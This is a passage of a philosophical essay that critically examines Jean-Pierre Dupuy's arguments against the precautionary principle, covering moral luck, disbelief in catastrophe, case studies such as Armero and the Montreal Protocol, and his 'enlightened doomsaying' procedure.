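Dupuy's second objection to the precautionary principle is that its defenders judge choices like bets, without regard to the result. He thinks later events can change whether a choice was morally right. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, meaning that a person deserves a different moral judgement because of something outside their control. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in a 1976 symposium with Thomas Nagel and expected it to sound like a contradiction.

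### The urn, the driver and the painter

Dupuy starts with an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are black and one-third are white. A person has to bet on the colour of a ball before drawing it. Black is the right bet every time, even though it will lose about one time in three. Someone who bet on white a third of the time, to match the urn, would win only 56% of the bets instead of 67%. A person who bets on black and draws a white ball has lost, but still made the right bet.

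His next case is a man who leaves a cocktail party knowing that he has drunk too much. He drives home in the rain, brakes too late at a red light and skids just past the pedestrian crossing. If the crossing is empty, he only gets a fright. If he kills a child there, people will judge him differently, both legally and morally, although he drove in exactly the same way. Dupuy thinks the outcome matters even if the driver was sober and did nothing wrong.

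The last case, from Williams, is loosely based on the life of Paul Gauguin. A painter leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to produce masterpieces, but he cannot know whether he has the talent. In Dupuy's simplified version, nobody can judge the decision until the painter has succeeded or failed, and calling it a bet would be "incredibly reductive".

### From Gauguin to humanity

Dupuy and Grinbaum give the clearest statement of the main premise in their paper on climate change. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

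1. People who judge a choice by probabilities consider only what the chooser could have known at the time.
2. The moral judgement of some choices also depends on what happens afterwards.
3. People who rely on probabilities, including defenders of precaution, therefore miss something morally important about those choices.
4. Humanity made a choice of this kind when it developed its technological powers. The result may be an irreversible catastrophe, or people may find a way to avert one, and nobody can tell which.
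5. People can therefore judge humanity's choice only afterwards.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. A judgement that depends partly on the outcome need not wait for it, since the drunk man was wrong to drive whether or not he hit anyone. Dupuy and Grinbaum compare society to this driver in their nanotechnology paper and to Gauguin in the climate paper. If society resembles the drunk driver, people can condemn its behaviour now, and an ordinary estimate of the risk explains why. Only the comparison with Gauguin suggests that they have to wait for the outcome.

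The contrast between the urn and the driver is also misleading, because Dupuy judges whether the bet was *rational* but judges whether the driving was *moral*. Suppose a trustee has to bet a child's savings on the urn, chooses black and loses. The family may well blame the trustee, although black was the better bet. And the drunk man's decision to drive is just as foolish if he meets nobody.

Williams was mainly concerned with rational justification. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains his example, success could make Gauguin's decision rational and still leave it morally wrong. Lang (2018) points out in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that Williams claimed only that success would give Gauguin a *basis* for thinking he had been justified, and allowed that his family could still complain. Similarly, even if humanity's technologies turn out well, the people they harm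 along the way may never have agreed to the gamble.

Williams also distinguished between two kinds of failure, which Dupuy does not do. If Gauguin is shipwrecked on the way to Tahiti, his project fails, but the failure does not show that he was wrong to try. If he arrives, paints for years and turns out to be mediocre, his decision was unjustified. By the same reasoning, an asteroid that destroyed civilisation would not show that people had been wrong to develop dangerous technologies, but an engineered pandemic might.

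### Rightness, blame and regret

Outcomes could affect how much blame people deserve without affecting whether their choices were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) separates judgements of right and wrong from judgements of blame, and notes that most of the debate concerns blame. Two drivers may have acted equally wrongly even if the one who killed a child is more to blame. An official choosing a policy needs to know which choice is right, so moral luck about blame would not be a reason to abandon probabilities.

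Dupuy's sober driver is a weak example even of moral luck about blame. Nagel (1979) writes in *Moral Luck* that a driver who is entirely without fault will feel terrible about killing a child but has nothing to reproach himself for. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*, the regret of having caused a harm oneself. A driver who had neglected to have his brakes checked would blame himself for the death, but he would blame himself only slightly for the same neglect if no child had run into the road. Nagel suggests that blame in such cases is roughly the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome, so without fault there is no blame, however bad the outcome.

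Nagel does support Dupuy on one important point, since he thinks the outcome of a political decision can change our judgement of it from positive to negative. The Decembrists, who persuaded troops to revolt against the Russian tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had succeeded. Because they failed, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments those troops suffered. But Nagel also sees the force of the opposite view, that people are responsible only for what they control, and he doubts that the conflict can be resolved.

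Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what someone is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. In his view, a murderer is responsible for a death and a would-be murderer whose victim trips at the right moment is not, but both are equally blameworthy. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, also denies that what people deserve depends on lucky or unlucky outcomes, and considers finding things out an essential part of moral responsibility. This could explain much of the blame that follows a disaster, because people suspect that those in charge should have found out more. By contrast, Rosell, in *Decisió, justificació i retrospectivitat*, largely agrees with Williams's conclusions and holds that what happens after a choice is relevant to its moral assessment. Dupuy therefore relies on a view that philosophers still dispute.

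Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, also count against Dupuy's expectation that moral judgement will differ between his two drunk drivers. When participants compared two people whose actions differed only in their outcomes, they tended to blame both equally. When each participant read about only one person, those who read about the worse outcome assigned more blame, almost entirely because they thought that person had been more negligent.

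Our descendants will see only one outcome. If it is a catastrophe, they will probably judge us harshly, as Dupuy expects, though perhaps partly because they overestimate how careless we were.

### Deciding before the outcome

Gauguin has to decide before he knows whether he will succeed, so telling him that only success will justify him does not help him. He can estimate his chances, but then he is treating the decision as a bet after all. On the usual view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends, his decision should be judged by the evidence he had, such as any reason to think that he was talented or that living in the South Seas would improve his painting. If he had never painted anything and just felt that he had greatness in him, his decision would be hard to defend even if he became a great artist.

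Nagel also doubts that moral judgement has to wait for the outcome. He imagines someone rushing upstairs after leaving a baby in a bath with the water running. This person already knows that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if it has not. The judgement they make once they know the outcome follows from this conditional one. Nagel argues that Gauguin could likewise have said before leaving that success would justify him and failure would make the act unforgivable, if his later judgement of himself were moral.

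This reply greatly weakens Dupuy's argument. If people know in advance how they would judge each outcome, they can weigh each judgement by the probability of that outcome, and all they learn later is which outcome occurred. Good probabilities are still difficult to find, but that is a separate objection.

Judging only by outcomes would also excuse reckless choices that happen to end well. If a government accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe for a small gain, there is a 90% chance that its choice will be judged right. Nagel avoids this by allowing that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result could make them right. That seems correct when a government risks civilisation for a small gain. But this is a judgement about risk, which people can make before they know the result.

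Dupuy and Grinbaum also need a standard for judging their own method before the outcome is known. They accept that the method's eventual success depends on moral luck, so they add a separate requirement that everyone involved agree, throughout the process, that they are following the procedure correctly. This is sensible, but it weakens their complaint that the precautionary principle ignores later outcomes. A principle for making decisions can be good even if people also use other standards to assess the results.

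Holding people responsible for outcomes can still influence their decisions by changing their incentives. Nagel compares moral luck to *strict liability*, the legal rule that people are liable for harm they cause even if they were not at fault. A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to be careful. But suppose the company owns assets worth 100 and its product has a 1% chance of causing damage of 10,000. The expected damage is 100, but the company's expected payment is only 1, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Liability is therefore a poor deterrent for the largest catastrophes.

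### When nobody is left to judge

The problem is worse for human extinction, because no descendants would be left to judge the choice. Dupuy says at the start of his 2007 article that his topic is the survival of humankind, yet the judges he imagines are our descendants, who must never be able to say "too late!"

Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that survivors would condemn, and another has a 10% chance of causing immediate extinction. Someone who cared only about avoiding condemnation by later generations would wrongly choose the second policy, since nobody would be alive to condemn it.

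Dupuy could reply that he means a situation in which no human life "worthy of the name" is possible, and that a few people might survive to judge it. He could also appeal to an imaginary judge. It makes sense to say now that if a technology kills everyone, its developers will have done something unforgivable, even if no one is alive afterwards. But then people can make the moral judgement today, and Dupuy would have to give up the claim that it can only be retrospective.

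### Anticipating regret

Dupuy answers the objection that a later judgement comes too late to be useful. He writes that although we cannot foresee the judgement itself, we can foresee that it will depend on the outcome, so there is still time to prevent the worst. This does not obviously improve on simply taking future regret into account.

In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, proposed theories in which people consider before choosing how much they might regret each option. Unlike minimax regret, these theories use probabilities. An official who weighs the two possible regrets in the earlier payoff table, 40 and 1,050, by their probabilities holds back when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 3.7%, the same threshold as before. If the official first squares both regrets, so that large ones count disproportionately, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. Anticipated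 regret can therefore justify much more caution without any information from the future.

Dupuy's answer gives officials less guidance than this. Whichever option they choose will later be judged by its outcome, and descendants could also blame them for banning a technology that would have saved many lives. To know which judgement to fear more, officials must still estimate how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. They also need to keep their concern for the victims separate from their fear of blame. An official who expects more blame for an accident than for a lost benefit may choose a policy that reduces the risk of blame but is worse for the public.

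Dupuy's approach does add something to theories of anticipated regret if people's values change, because those theories normally evaluate every outcome by the chooser's present values. On the most refined reading of Williams that Lang considers, success changes Gauguin's outlook, and he can fully endorse his decision only from the new outlook. Technology could similarly change the outlook of whole societies. Dupuy and Grinbaum want people to keep revising the norms by which they judge the future, which is why they call their method "normative".

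But changed values also make the later judgement less trustworthy. Lang imagines another Gauguin, who paints badly but eventually decides that the attempt was worthwhile, and warns that a person's outlook can get worse as well as better. People born long after the last wild forests were gone might not miss them, but this would not show that their ancestors were right to cut them down.

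## Knowing about a catastrophe without believing in it

Dupuy's third objection concerns people who never begin to weigh a choice. In his 2007 article, he writes that the obstacle to action "is not uncertainty, scientific or otherwise", but the impossibility of believing that the worst will happen. If he is right, people would still do nothing about a danger even if scientists removed every doubt about it.

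Dupuy and Grinbaum take a milder position in their 2005 paper on climate change. They write that the obstacle is "not just uncertainty" and that disbelief is at least as important, and they concede that people sometimes do see a catastrophe coming and adjust. Dupuy had already used the strong wording in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003), so he did not simply harden his view later. Perhaps Grinbaum was more cautious. The milder version is much easier to defend, since a single case of people acting in time would refute the claim that doing so is impossible.

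The 2005 paper also explains the disbelief in a way that undermines the stronger version. Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that people need information and experience in order to act, and have neither for a singular event. Given a choice between something fairly bad, something unknown and doing nothing, they do nothing. Dupuy and Grinbaum link this to the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described. But if missing information stops people from acting, then uncertainty is a cause of their inaction and not just an alibi for it.

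### Whether knowledge requires belief

Dupuy and Grinbaum write that someone can know that P "but still not believe in P", contrary to a basic assumption of epistemic logic. The assumption is

K*p* → B*p*

where B means "I believe that". Most epistemologists accept it, because they think of knowledge as true belief that meets some further standard. When Edmund Gettier attacked the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, he argued that such a belief could fall short of knowledge, and left the requirement of belief alone. It also sounds contradictory to say "I know that the dam is unsound, but I don't believe it is." And a mayor who reads an accurate report about the dam and rejects it has received the information, but does not know that the dam is unsound.

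A few philosophers deny that knowing something requires believing it. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who insists he never learned any English history, yet gives the right dates for several events when quizzed. Radford thought the man knew the dates without believing them.

Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel tested such cases on ordinary speakers in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013). In one of their five stories, a student who studied for an exam panics and writes down the correct date while thinking it is a guess. In another, a driver learns that a bridge is closed and later drives toward it out of habit. Participants were more willing to say that these people *knew* the fact than that they *believed* it.

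The driver resembles the people Dupuy describes, since he has the information but does not act on it. But David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in the same year that "believe" can refer either to what someone has in mind at the moment or to what they have stored in memory. When Rose and Schaffer specified the second meaning, most participants said that the characters believed the fact as well.

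Wesley Buckwalter, Rose and John Turri later distinguished "thin" belief, taking something to be true, from "thick" belief, which also involves feeling or commitment. The best version of Dupuy's claim is probably that people think the catastrophe is coming, but the thought does not move them. The phrase "believe *in*" suggests something like this, and this version does not conflict with epistemic logic. It is also a much less dramatic claim, because the driver needs a sign at the turning, yet nobody would say that he finds it impossible to believe in the closed bridge.

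Dupuy quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he felt a kind of admiration for how easily something so terrible had become real. He had correctly judged that war was likely, but it had not felt real to him. But Bergson had no power to prevent the war, and the generals who had some influence believed in it and had been planning for it for years. Their plans to mobilise quickly probably made it harder to stop.

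### The inverse principle

Dupuy's main evidence about communities is the "inverse principle of risk evaluation", which the English researcher David Fleming proposed in 1996. According to this principle, a community's willingness to recognise a risk depends on the extent to which it thinks solutions exist. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that people flatly deny a risk if dealing with it would require adopting a radically unfamiliar way of life. They say that Fleming relied on numerous examples, but they repeat none of them.

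A 2014 experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay supports the idea. They described a possible remedy for global warming to Americans, then asked them whether they agreed with a scientific estimate of the warming. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the estimate when the remedy was government regulation and 55% agreed when it relied on the free market, although the evidence for warming was the same in both cases.

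This disbelief is real, but it comes from dislike of the remedy. Fleming's principle therefore suggests that the lack of an acceptable solution is the more basic obstacle, and that people will more readily believe in a danger once engineers or politicians have made it easier to avoid. That fits poorly with Dupuy's claim that the main obstacle is conceptual.

### The certainty effect

Dupuy and Grinbaum also rely on experiments by Tversky and Kahneman. The choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 was the first of three problems in one of them:

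| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | a sure $30 (78% chose it) | an 80% chance of $45 (22%) |
| Problem 2: a 75% chance of getting nothing, otherwise the choice on the right | a sure $30 (74%) | an 80% chance of $45 (26%) |
| Problem 3 | a 25% chance of $30 (42%) | a 20% chance of $45 (58%) |

Let *u* be the utility of a sum of money, with *u*(0) = 0. Someone who takes the sure $30 in the first problem shows that

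*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(45)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.20 × *u*(45)

so the same person should choose the 25% chance of $30 in the third problem. Most people chose the other option. This conflicts with expected utility however much the money is worth to them. People give extra weight to certainty, which Tversky and Kahneman called the *certainty effect*.

The second problem offers the same overall odds as the third, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, but people answered it like the first. They treated the $30 as certain although they had only a 25% chance of reaching the stage that offered it. Dupuy and Grinbaum see the same illusion in climate policy. They argue that a strong economy looks like a sure asset if disaster strikes, so people favor it over measures that would only make disaster less likely. This is plausible, but Dupuy and Grinbaum do not show that any government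 reasoned this way.

These participants all believed the odds but weighed them oddly. Dupuy and Grinbaum also report Tversky and Kahneman's remark that a certain loss feels worse than a merely probable one. This could explain a good deal of inaction, because the cost of a precaution is usually certain and the catastrophe is not. If so, uncertainty about the catastrophe is part of the obstacle to action, which Dupuy denied in 2007.

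Dupuy and Grinbaum also cite an experiment in which Leda Cosmides and John Tooby asked people about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Most respondents, including doctors, said that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill. The right answer is about 2%, because for every sick person who tests positive, about 50 healthy people do too. Dupuy and Grinbaum fairly conclude that people are bad at handling probabilities, but these respondents overestimated a rare danger almost fiftyfold rather than underestimating it.

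### Flood warnings on the Yamuna

As a real case of disbelief, Dupuy and Grinbaum quote Sharma's study of floods in India, *Communication strategies for floods risk reduction in Yamuna river-bed squatters*, which reports a "distinct attitude of indifference towards the warnings". But they replaced part of the passage with an ellipsis, and the omission changes its meaning. Sharma attributes the indifference to the last link in the warning system, between the authorities and the community, which is "either totally missing, or grossly inadequate".

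The study is about people living in huts on the Yamuna riverbed in Delhi. Officials receive a forecast about two days before high water. A policeman walks through the settlement telling residents that the water will rise and that they should make their arrangements. He does not say when the flood will come, how long it will last or which areas it will cover.

Residents hear this warning almost every year. The river had passed its danger mark 27 times in 35 years, and Sharma lists three recent high-magnitude floods, in 1978, 1995 and 1998. If those were the only severe ones in the period, about eight in nine warnings came before a flood that was not severe. Residents who paid little attention were responding sensibly to a weak signal. The danger was also a recurring one, so the case does not support a theory about catastrophes without precedent.

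Some residents also have good reasons to stay in a place they know to be dangerous. In 101Reporters' *Between flood and survival*, a woman named Sharda says she can earn 1,000 rupees a day selling vegetables in Delhi, compared with 300 to 400 in her village, and that leaving would ruin her children's future.

### Nevado del Ruiz

On 13 November 1985, the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and melted part of its ice cap. The meltwater picked up soil and rock as it ran down the valleys, and the mudflow buried the town of Armero, killing more than 20,000 people. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote a question about how the disaster took so many people by surprise despite accurate risk assessments and intensive public education. The question opens *The Warning Period* (1991), a chapter of an inquiry by the US National Research Council, and the rest of the chapter answers it.

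Scientists had identified the danger. According to another chapter, the National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, Colombia's geological institute reported in October that catastrophic mudflows were certain if the volcano erupted, and its maps showed all of Armero under mud. But the institute could not say whether or when the volcano would erupt. Worldwide, earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time, and geologists who climbed to the summit the day before the eruption saw no clear sign that an explosion was imminent.

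Few other people understood the threat. The last great mudflow on the site of Armero had been in 1845, and a Civil Defense booklet from 1985 on about a dozen hazards did not mention volcanoes. On the day itself:

- Ash began to fall on the town at about 5 p.m., and local voices, including a priest at evening mass, urged people to stay calm.
- At around 7.30 p.m., the regional Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone in Armero had systematically warned the residents.
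- The main eruption began just after 9 p.m., during a storm that kept cutting off the electricity. Civil Defense officials tried to reach Armero by radio and failed.
- The mud arrived after 11 p.m. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour.

The mayor had heard that mud was coming, but apparently imagined it would move slowly. Some people told the inquiry that the mud swept him away while he was saying over his radio that he did not think there was much danger. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) concludes that the town's officials never recognised the risk.

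Disbelief clearly contributed to these deaths, but the inquiry gives no clear example of a person who knew about the danger and still did not believe in it, as Dupuy's theory requires. The people who knew most about the danger believed in it and tried to act, and those who doubted it had not understood what a mudflow could do.

The national government comes closest to fitting Dupuy's account. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, describes a long period of institutional scepticism, which supports Dupuy. But the scepticism ended with a small eruption on 11 September, two months before the disaster. Voight, who calls the catastrophe "a calculated risk", thinks the government mostly acted responsibly after that but would not accept the economic and political costs of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

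As a rough calculation, suppose there was a 25% chance of a large eruption within a year, with every day equally likely. The chance on a given day was then about 1 in 1,500, so a one-day evacuation would almost certainly have been a false alarm. Yet with 22,000 lives at risk, each day of waiting meant 15 expected deaths on average. A siren and a rehearsed escape route would have avoided most of this dilemma, because officials could have prepared them without knowing when the volcano would erupt. The officials had planned a meeting for 15 November, partly to decide how to pass a warning on to the public.

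When the volcano erupted again four years later, the authorities evacuated people and nobody died, according to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*, which credits better procedures. Dupuy, who claims that governments wait for a catastrophe before they act, could answer that Colombians now believed in the danger because they had seen it. Both explanations fit the second eruption, so it doesn't show which is right.

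### Inaction by people who believe

Even a government that fully believes a catastrophe is coming may not act when many countries share the benefits of a precaution. Suppose that 100 similar countries face a common danger. Each can adopt a measure that costs it 10 and reduces expected damage worldwide by 50, including 0.5 at home. A country that acts alone has a net loss of 9.5, but if all 100 act, each has a net gain of 40. However vividly it imagines the disaster, a government that cares only about its own country will wait for the others to act, which economists call *free-riding*.

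Politicians may also expect no credit for preventing a catastrophe. Dupuy points out that a prevented catastrophe still seems impossible, and the efforts to prevent it look useless afterwards. This gives even a politician who fully believes in the danger a reason to neglect it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

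Disbelief can be distinguished from free-riding by how people protect themselves. Free-riders should avoid paying for common measures but still protect their own property, whereas people who do not believe in the danger should not pay for either. In 2019, Asaf Bernstein, Matthew Gustafson and Ryan Lewis found that American homes exposed to rising seas sold for about 7% less than similar unexposed homes. Many buyers evidently believed in a flood that had not happened yet. A year later, Markus Baldauf and colleagues found that the discount was larger in neighbourhoods where more people believed in climate change. Disbelief therefore affects behaviour too, but it varies from place to place, which it would not do if people were unable to believe in a catastrophe before it happened.

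### The Montreal Protocol

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer without waiting for proof or disaster. In the Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, they agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still in dispute. Expedition results that strongly implicated chlorine came out two weeks after the signing, and an international panel confirmed the link in 1988.

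Dupuy could reply that the hole over Antarctica had made the catastrophe visible, and this probably did help. But the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of the scientific basis for the treaty because nobody had yet explained it. The United States had already banned most aerosol sprays containing these gases in 1978, while the danger was still a prediction from chemistry and seven years before anyone reported the hole.

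The ozone treaty fits Fleming's principle better than it fits Dupuy's diagnosis. Aerosol makers had substitutes in the 1970s, and by 1986 the largest producer, DuPont, said it could develop others within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Costs and benefits explain the outcome equally well, without assuming that Americans could believe in one catastrophe but not the other. In 2007 Sunstein compared the ozone and climate treaties, using estimates from the time they were negotiated or soon after. Cutting chlorofluorocarbons would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change would cost it $325 billion and bring it benefits of $12 billion. The United States ratified the first treaty and rejected the second.

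Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, so the figures for Kyoto may reflect how governments saw their interests more than what those interests were. Disbelief could have influenced those figures. Even so, costs and free-riding account for most of the difference between the two treaties, and disbelief seems to be a secondary cause that matters more when the remedy is expensive.

### A rule against an excuse

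The precautionary principle is not a theory of why people fail to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes several ways to read such principles, including as standards of evidence and as rules about which arguments people may use. The Rio Declaration fits the last reading because it rules out one reason for postponing a measure already proposed.

If uncertainty is only an alibi for inaction, as Dupuy says, the precautionary principle is useful because it takes that alibi away. People do use the alibi. In 1969 an executive of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". But the principle's usefulness is limited, because opponents who lose this excuse can turn to another, such as cost. Gee, in *More or less precaution?*, finds that societies have a limited capacity to forestall disasters, especially when powerful economic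 and political interests oppose action. A rule about evidence does little to weaken those interests.

A legal duty can also make up for a lack of conviction. Builders follow earthquake codes without picturing an earthquake. If Colombian law had required towns below the volcano to clear their riverside districts whenever ash fell, the mayor of Armero could have saved thousands of people even if he believed there was no danger. Legislators would have had to take the threat seriously enough to pass that law, but only once, and they could have studied the maps without the pressure of an emergency.

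## Dupuy's alternative: treating the catastrophe as a fixed future

Dupuy wants to change what people believe about a danger, whereas a law can make them guard against it without believing in it. Under *enlightened doomsaying*, people treat a catastrophe as a fixed part of the future in order to avoid it. He and Grinbaum turned this idea into a procedure, *ongoing normative assessment*, which they intend for everyone from a single research group to a whole society to use as part of their usual work.

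### The procedure

Dupuy and Grinbaum's instructions are abstract, so consider a coastal region that the sea may one day flood. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Agree on an image of the future.** The government, the port, the insurers and the residents use research and public debate to settle on a description, such as "a great flood will destroy the port".
2. **Publish it and plan around it.** Institutions make the image a *focal point*, which everyone takes as given when making their own plans. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that institutions already do this for the future of the economy.
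3. **Keep revising it.** People's reactions change the future, so no forecast stays valid for long. The parties also revise the norms by which they judge what they foresee.
4. **Check the procedure.** It succeeds if all the parties agree, throughout, that they are applying it correctly. Whether the region escapes the flood is a separate question, which Dupuy and Grinbaum leave to moral luck.

Everyone has to take part because words like "credible" and "sufficiently" will at first mean something different to each party. If only a few officials follow the method, they are just acting on their own.

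Dupuy and Grinbaum reject the more familiar methods of forecasting and scenario planning. A plain forecast treats society like a physical system and ignores how people will react to the forecast. Scenario planning allows for human choices but presents several possible futures, and they think this lets people turn away from the catastrophe towards a more pleasant one. They quote Tversky and his fellow psychologist Eldar Shafir, who found in 1992 that people are bad at thinking through the branches of a decision tree.

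In one of Shafir and Tversky's experiments, each of two players did better by competing, whatever the other did, although both did better if both cooperated than if both competed. Only 3% of players cooperated after learning that the other had competed, and 16% after learning that the other had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they did not know. This shows that people reason poorly about branching possibilities, as Dupuy and Grinbaum say, but the players cooperated most when they were uncertain. Replacing several possible futures with one might therefore make people think more clearly but cooperate less.

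The theory behind the procedure is *projected time*. In the ordinary picture, time branches, and a flood that people prevent remains something that could have happened. In projected time there is only one future, and anything outside it is impossible. People act on the future they expect, and their actions affect that future, so a prediction is acceptable only if people's reaction to it helps bring it about. Dupuy calls such a prediction a *fixed point*. The forecast of a 40-minute motorway delay, which came true because of how drivers reacted to it, was an example.

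### From French planning to a repulsive future

Dupuy models the procedure on French economic planning under Pierre Massé, who directed it from 1959 to 1966. According to the economist Roger Guesnerie, whom Dupuy quotes in his 2007 article, the planners used consultation and research to find an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to trigger the actions that would make it come true.

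Suppose a steelmaker and a carmaker each gain 10 if both expand, while a firm that expands alone loses 5. If both expect stagnation, neither expands, and if both expect growth, both expand, so either expectation proves correct. A credible plan can move them from expecting stagnation to expecting growth without coercion.

It is hard to tell how much this method contributed to French growth, since West Germany grew faster in the 1950s without a comparable plan. An agreed future can also fail to come about because of an event nobody included in it, as when the 1973 oil crisis overturned the forecasts of the French plan then in force.

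For catastrophes, Dupuy and Grinbaum reverse the formula. The image must be "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and credible enough to make people prevent it. Their nanotechnology paper presents the hopeful image first and the catastrophic one as its inverse, while their climate paper starts with the catastrophe and treats a desirable future as the simpler case. They wrote the two papers at about the same time, so the difference probably reflects the subjects, since nanotechnology offered potential benefits as well as dangers and hardly anyone hopes for a climate disaster.

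The two papers also give different warnings. In the climate paper, Dupuy and Grinbaum doubt that the promise of a rosy future would persuade people to accept years of hardship, even if that course had the highest expected utility. They think people may need to fear losing something before they realise its value. In the nanotechnology paper, they warn that people become paralysed if the future looks irreparably catastrophic. They add that a prediction made too early is not credible, while one made too late describes something people can no longer change. They conclude that people must find a balance, but do not say how.

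The reversed formula seems self-defeating. Suppose the region announces that a flood will destroy the port. If residents believe this, they build a barrier, the port survives, and the announcement was false. The problem is worse in projected time, where a flood that never happens was impossible all along, so it is unclear how it could have given anyone a reason to build. Dupuy compares this to a fictional judge who kills people because they are going to commit crimes, which they then never commit. The plan for economic growth avoids this problem because believing in growth helps to produce it.

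Dupuy acknowledges in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) that ordinary warnings also avoid the paradox. The French traffic service Bison Futé tells drivers how bad the roads would be if they all kept to their plans. If enough of them travel on another day, the roads stay clear, and the warning was still correct. The coastal region could likewise announce that the port will flood *unless* it builds a barrier.

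Dupuy wants more than this because of his third charge, that people cannot believe in a catastrophe that is only possible. The case for his procedure therefore depends on that charge. Where people do take conditional warnings seriously, as American governments did when chemists warned about the ozone layer, there is no need to treat the catastrophe as fixed.

### A catastrophe with a small weight

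Dupuy's solution is to add a condition to the formula, so that the image should trigger the actions that would prevent the catastrophe, "barring an accident." The flood then remains in the future, but with a very small weight, ε. If the weight were zero, the flood would disappear from the future and people would have no reason to guard against it. He writes that deterrence works with a probability of 1 − ε *because* there is a probability ε that it will fail.

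Dupuy and Grinbaum's real example is Sir John Stevens, then head of London's Metropolitan Police. In March 2004, he said the police had stopped terrorist attacks but that there was "an inevitability that some sort of attack will get through". He added that his job was to make sure it did not happen.

Stevens's remark makes sense without assuming that the future is fixed. If terrorists attempt 50 attacks and the police have a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. An officer can expect this and still try to stop every attack. But this reasoning requires many separate attacks, so it does not apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

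On 7 July 2005, bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. Dupuy could describe this as the accident that his formula allows for, and if no attack had succeeded, he could have said that his method had worked, so neither outcome would have counted against it.

### Whether the weight is a probability

Dupuy has given conflicting accounts of the weight ε. In both papers with Grinbaum, it is "not the objective probability" of the catastrophe and has nothing to do with how often the catastrophe occurs. In the 2007 article, he calls it a probability. In 2020, he again denies that it can be one, because probabilities apply to alternatives, whereas a fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence. The 2007 article began as a talk in April 2005, only months after he and Grinbaum had finished the climate paper, so he did not simply change his mind and later return to his old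 view.

It makes a great difference which account is right. If ε is the chance of the catastrophe in any one year, and it stays constant, the chance of escaping for a century is (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of escaping for 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

All three yearly figures are small, but a society that accepted the first would probably suffer the catastrophe within a century. If ε is not a probability, nobody can use it to tell which row a society is in, or whether the procedure has made that society safer.

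Dupuy compares ε to the probabilities of quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a combination of two states. This comparison does not distinguish ε from a frequency, because if a quantum state gives one result a probability of 1%, physicists expect that result in about 1% of repeated measurements. By 2020, Dupuy no longer wanted to rely on the analogy because he thought it would raise too many problems, and he kept only the word "indeterminacy".

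Dupuy also wants the weight of a major catastrophe to be as small as possible. But no weight satisfies this rule, because any positive weight could be halved, and at zero the deterrent is supposed to stop working.

An ordinary probability can do much of what Dupuy wants from ε. Suppose that when officials announce a chance *p* of a flood, people take precautions that reduce the actual chance to

20% − 4*p*

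or to zero if *p* is 5% or more. If officials announce that a flood is certain, people remove the danger and the announcement is false. If they announce that there is no danger, people do nothing and the chance is 20%, so that is false too. Only an announcement of 4% comes true.

This supports Dupuy's idea that an accurate public forecast may have to leave some chance of catastrophe. But 4% is not a vanishingly small weight, and officials cannot choose it, because it depends on how people react. They could make the region safer by announcing 5%, but that forecast would be false. Accuracy and safety can therefore conflict, and Dupuy's search for a fixed point favours accuracy.

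In 2020, Dupuy gave a better illustration than the London police. He writes that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during and after the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence did not work and that "we lucked out". Dupuy replies that these near misses may have protected people from complacency.

Near misses probably make leaders more careful, but they are also dangerous. If there were 30 of them and each had a 2% chance of turning into a war, the chance of getting through all of them without a war was only about 55%. Fewer near misses would have made the world safer at the time, but on Dupuy's account they would also have weakened the fear that kept it safe. Whether that fear justified the risk depends on how likely war was with and without it, and Dupuy wants to avoid relying on such probabilities.

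### Inevitable but not certain

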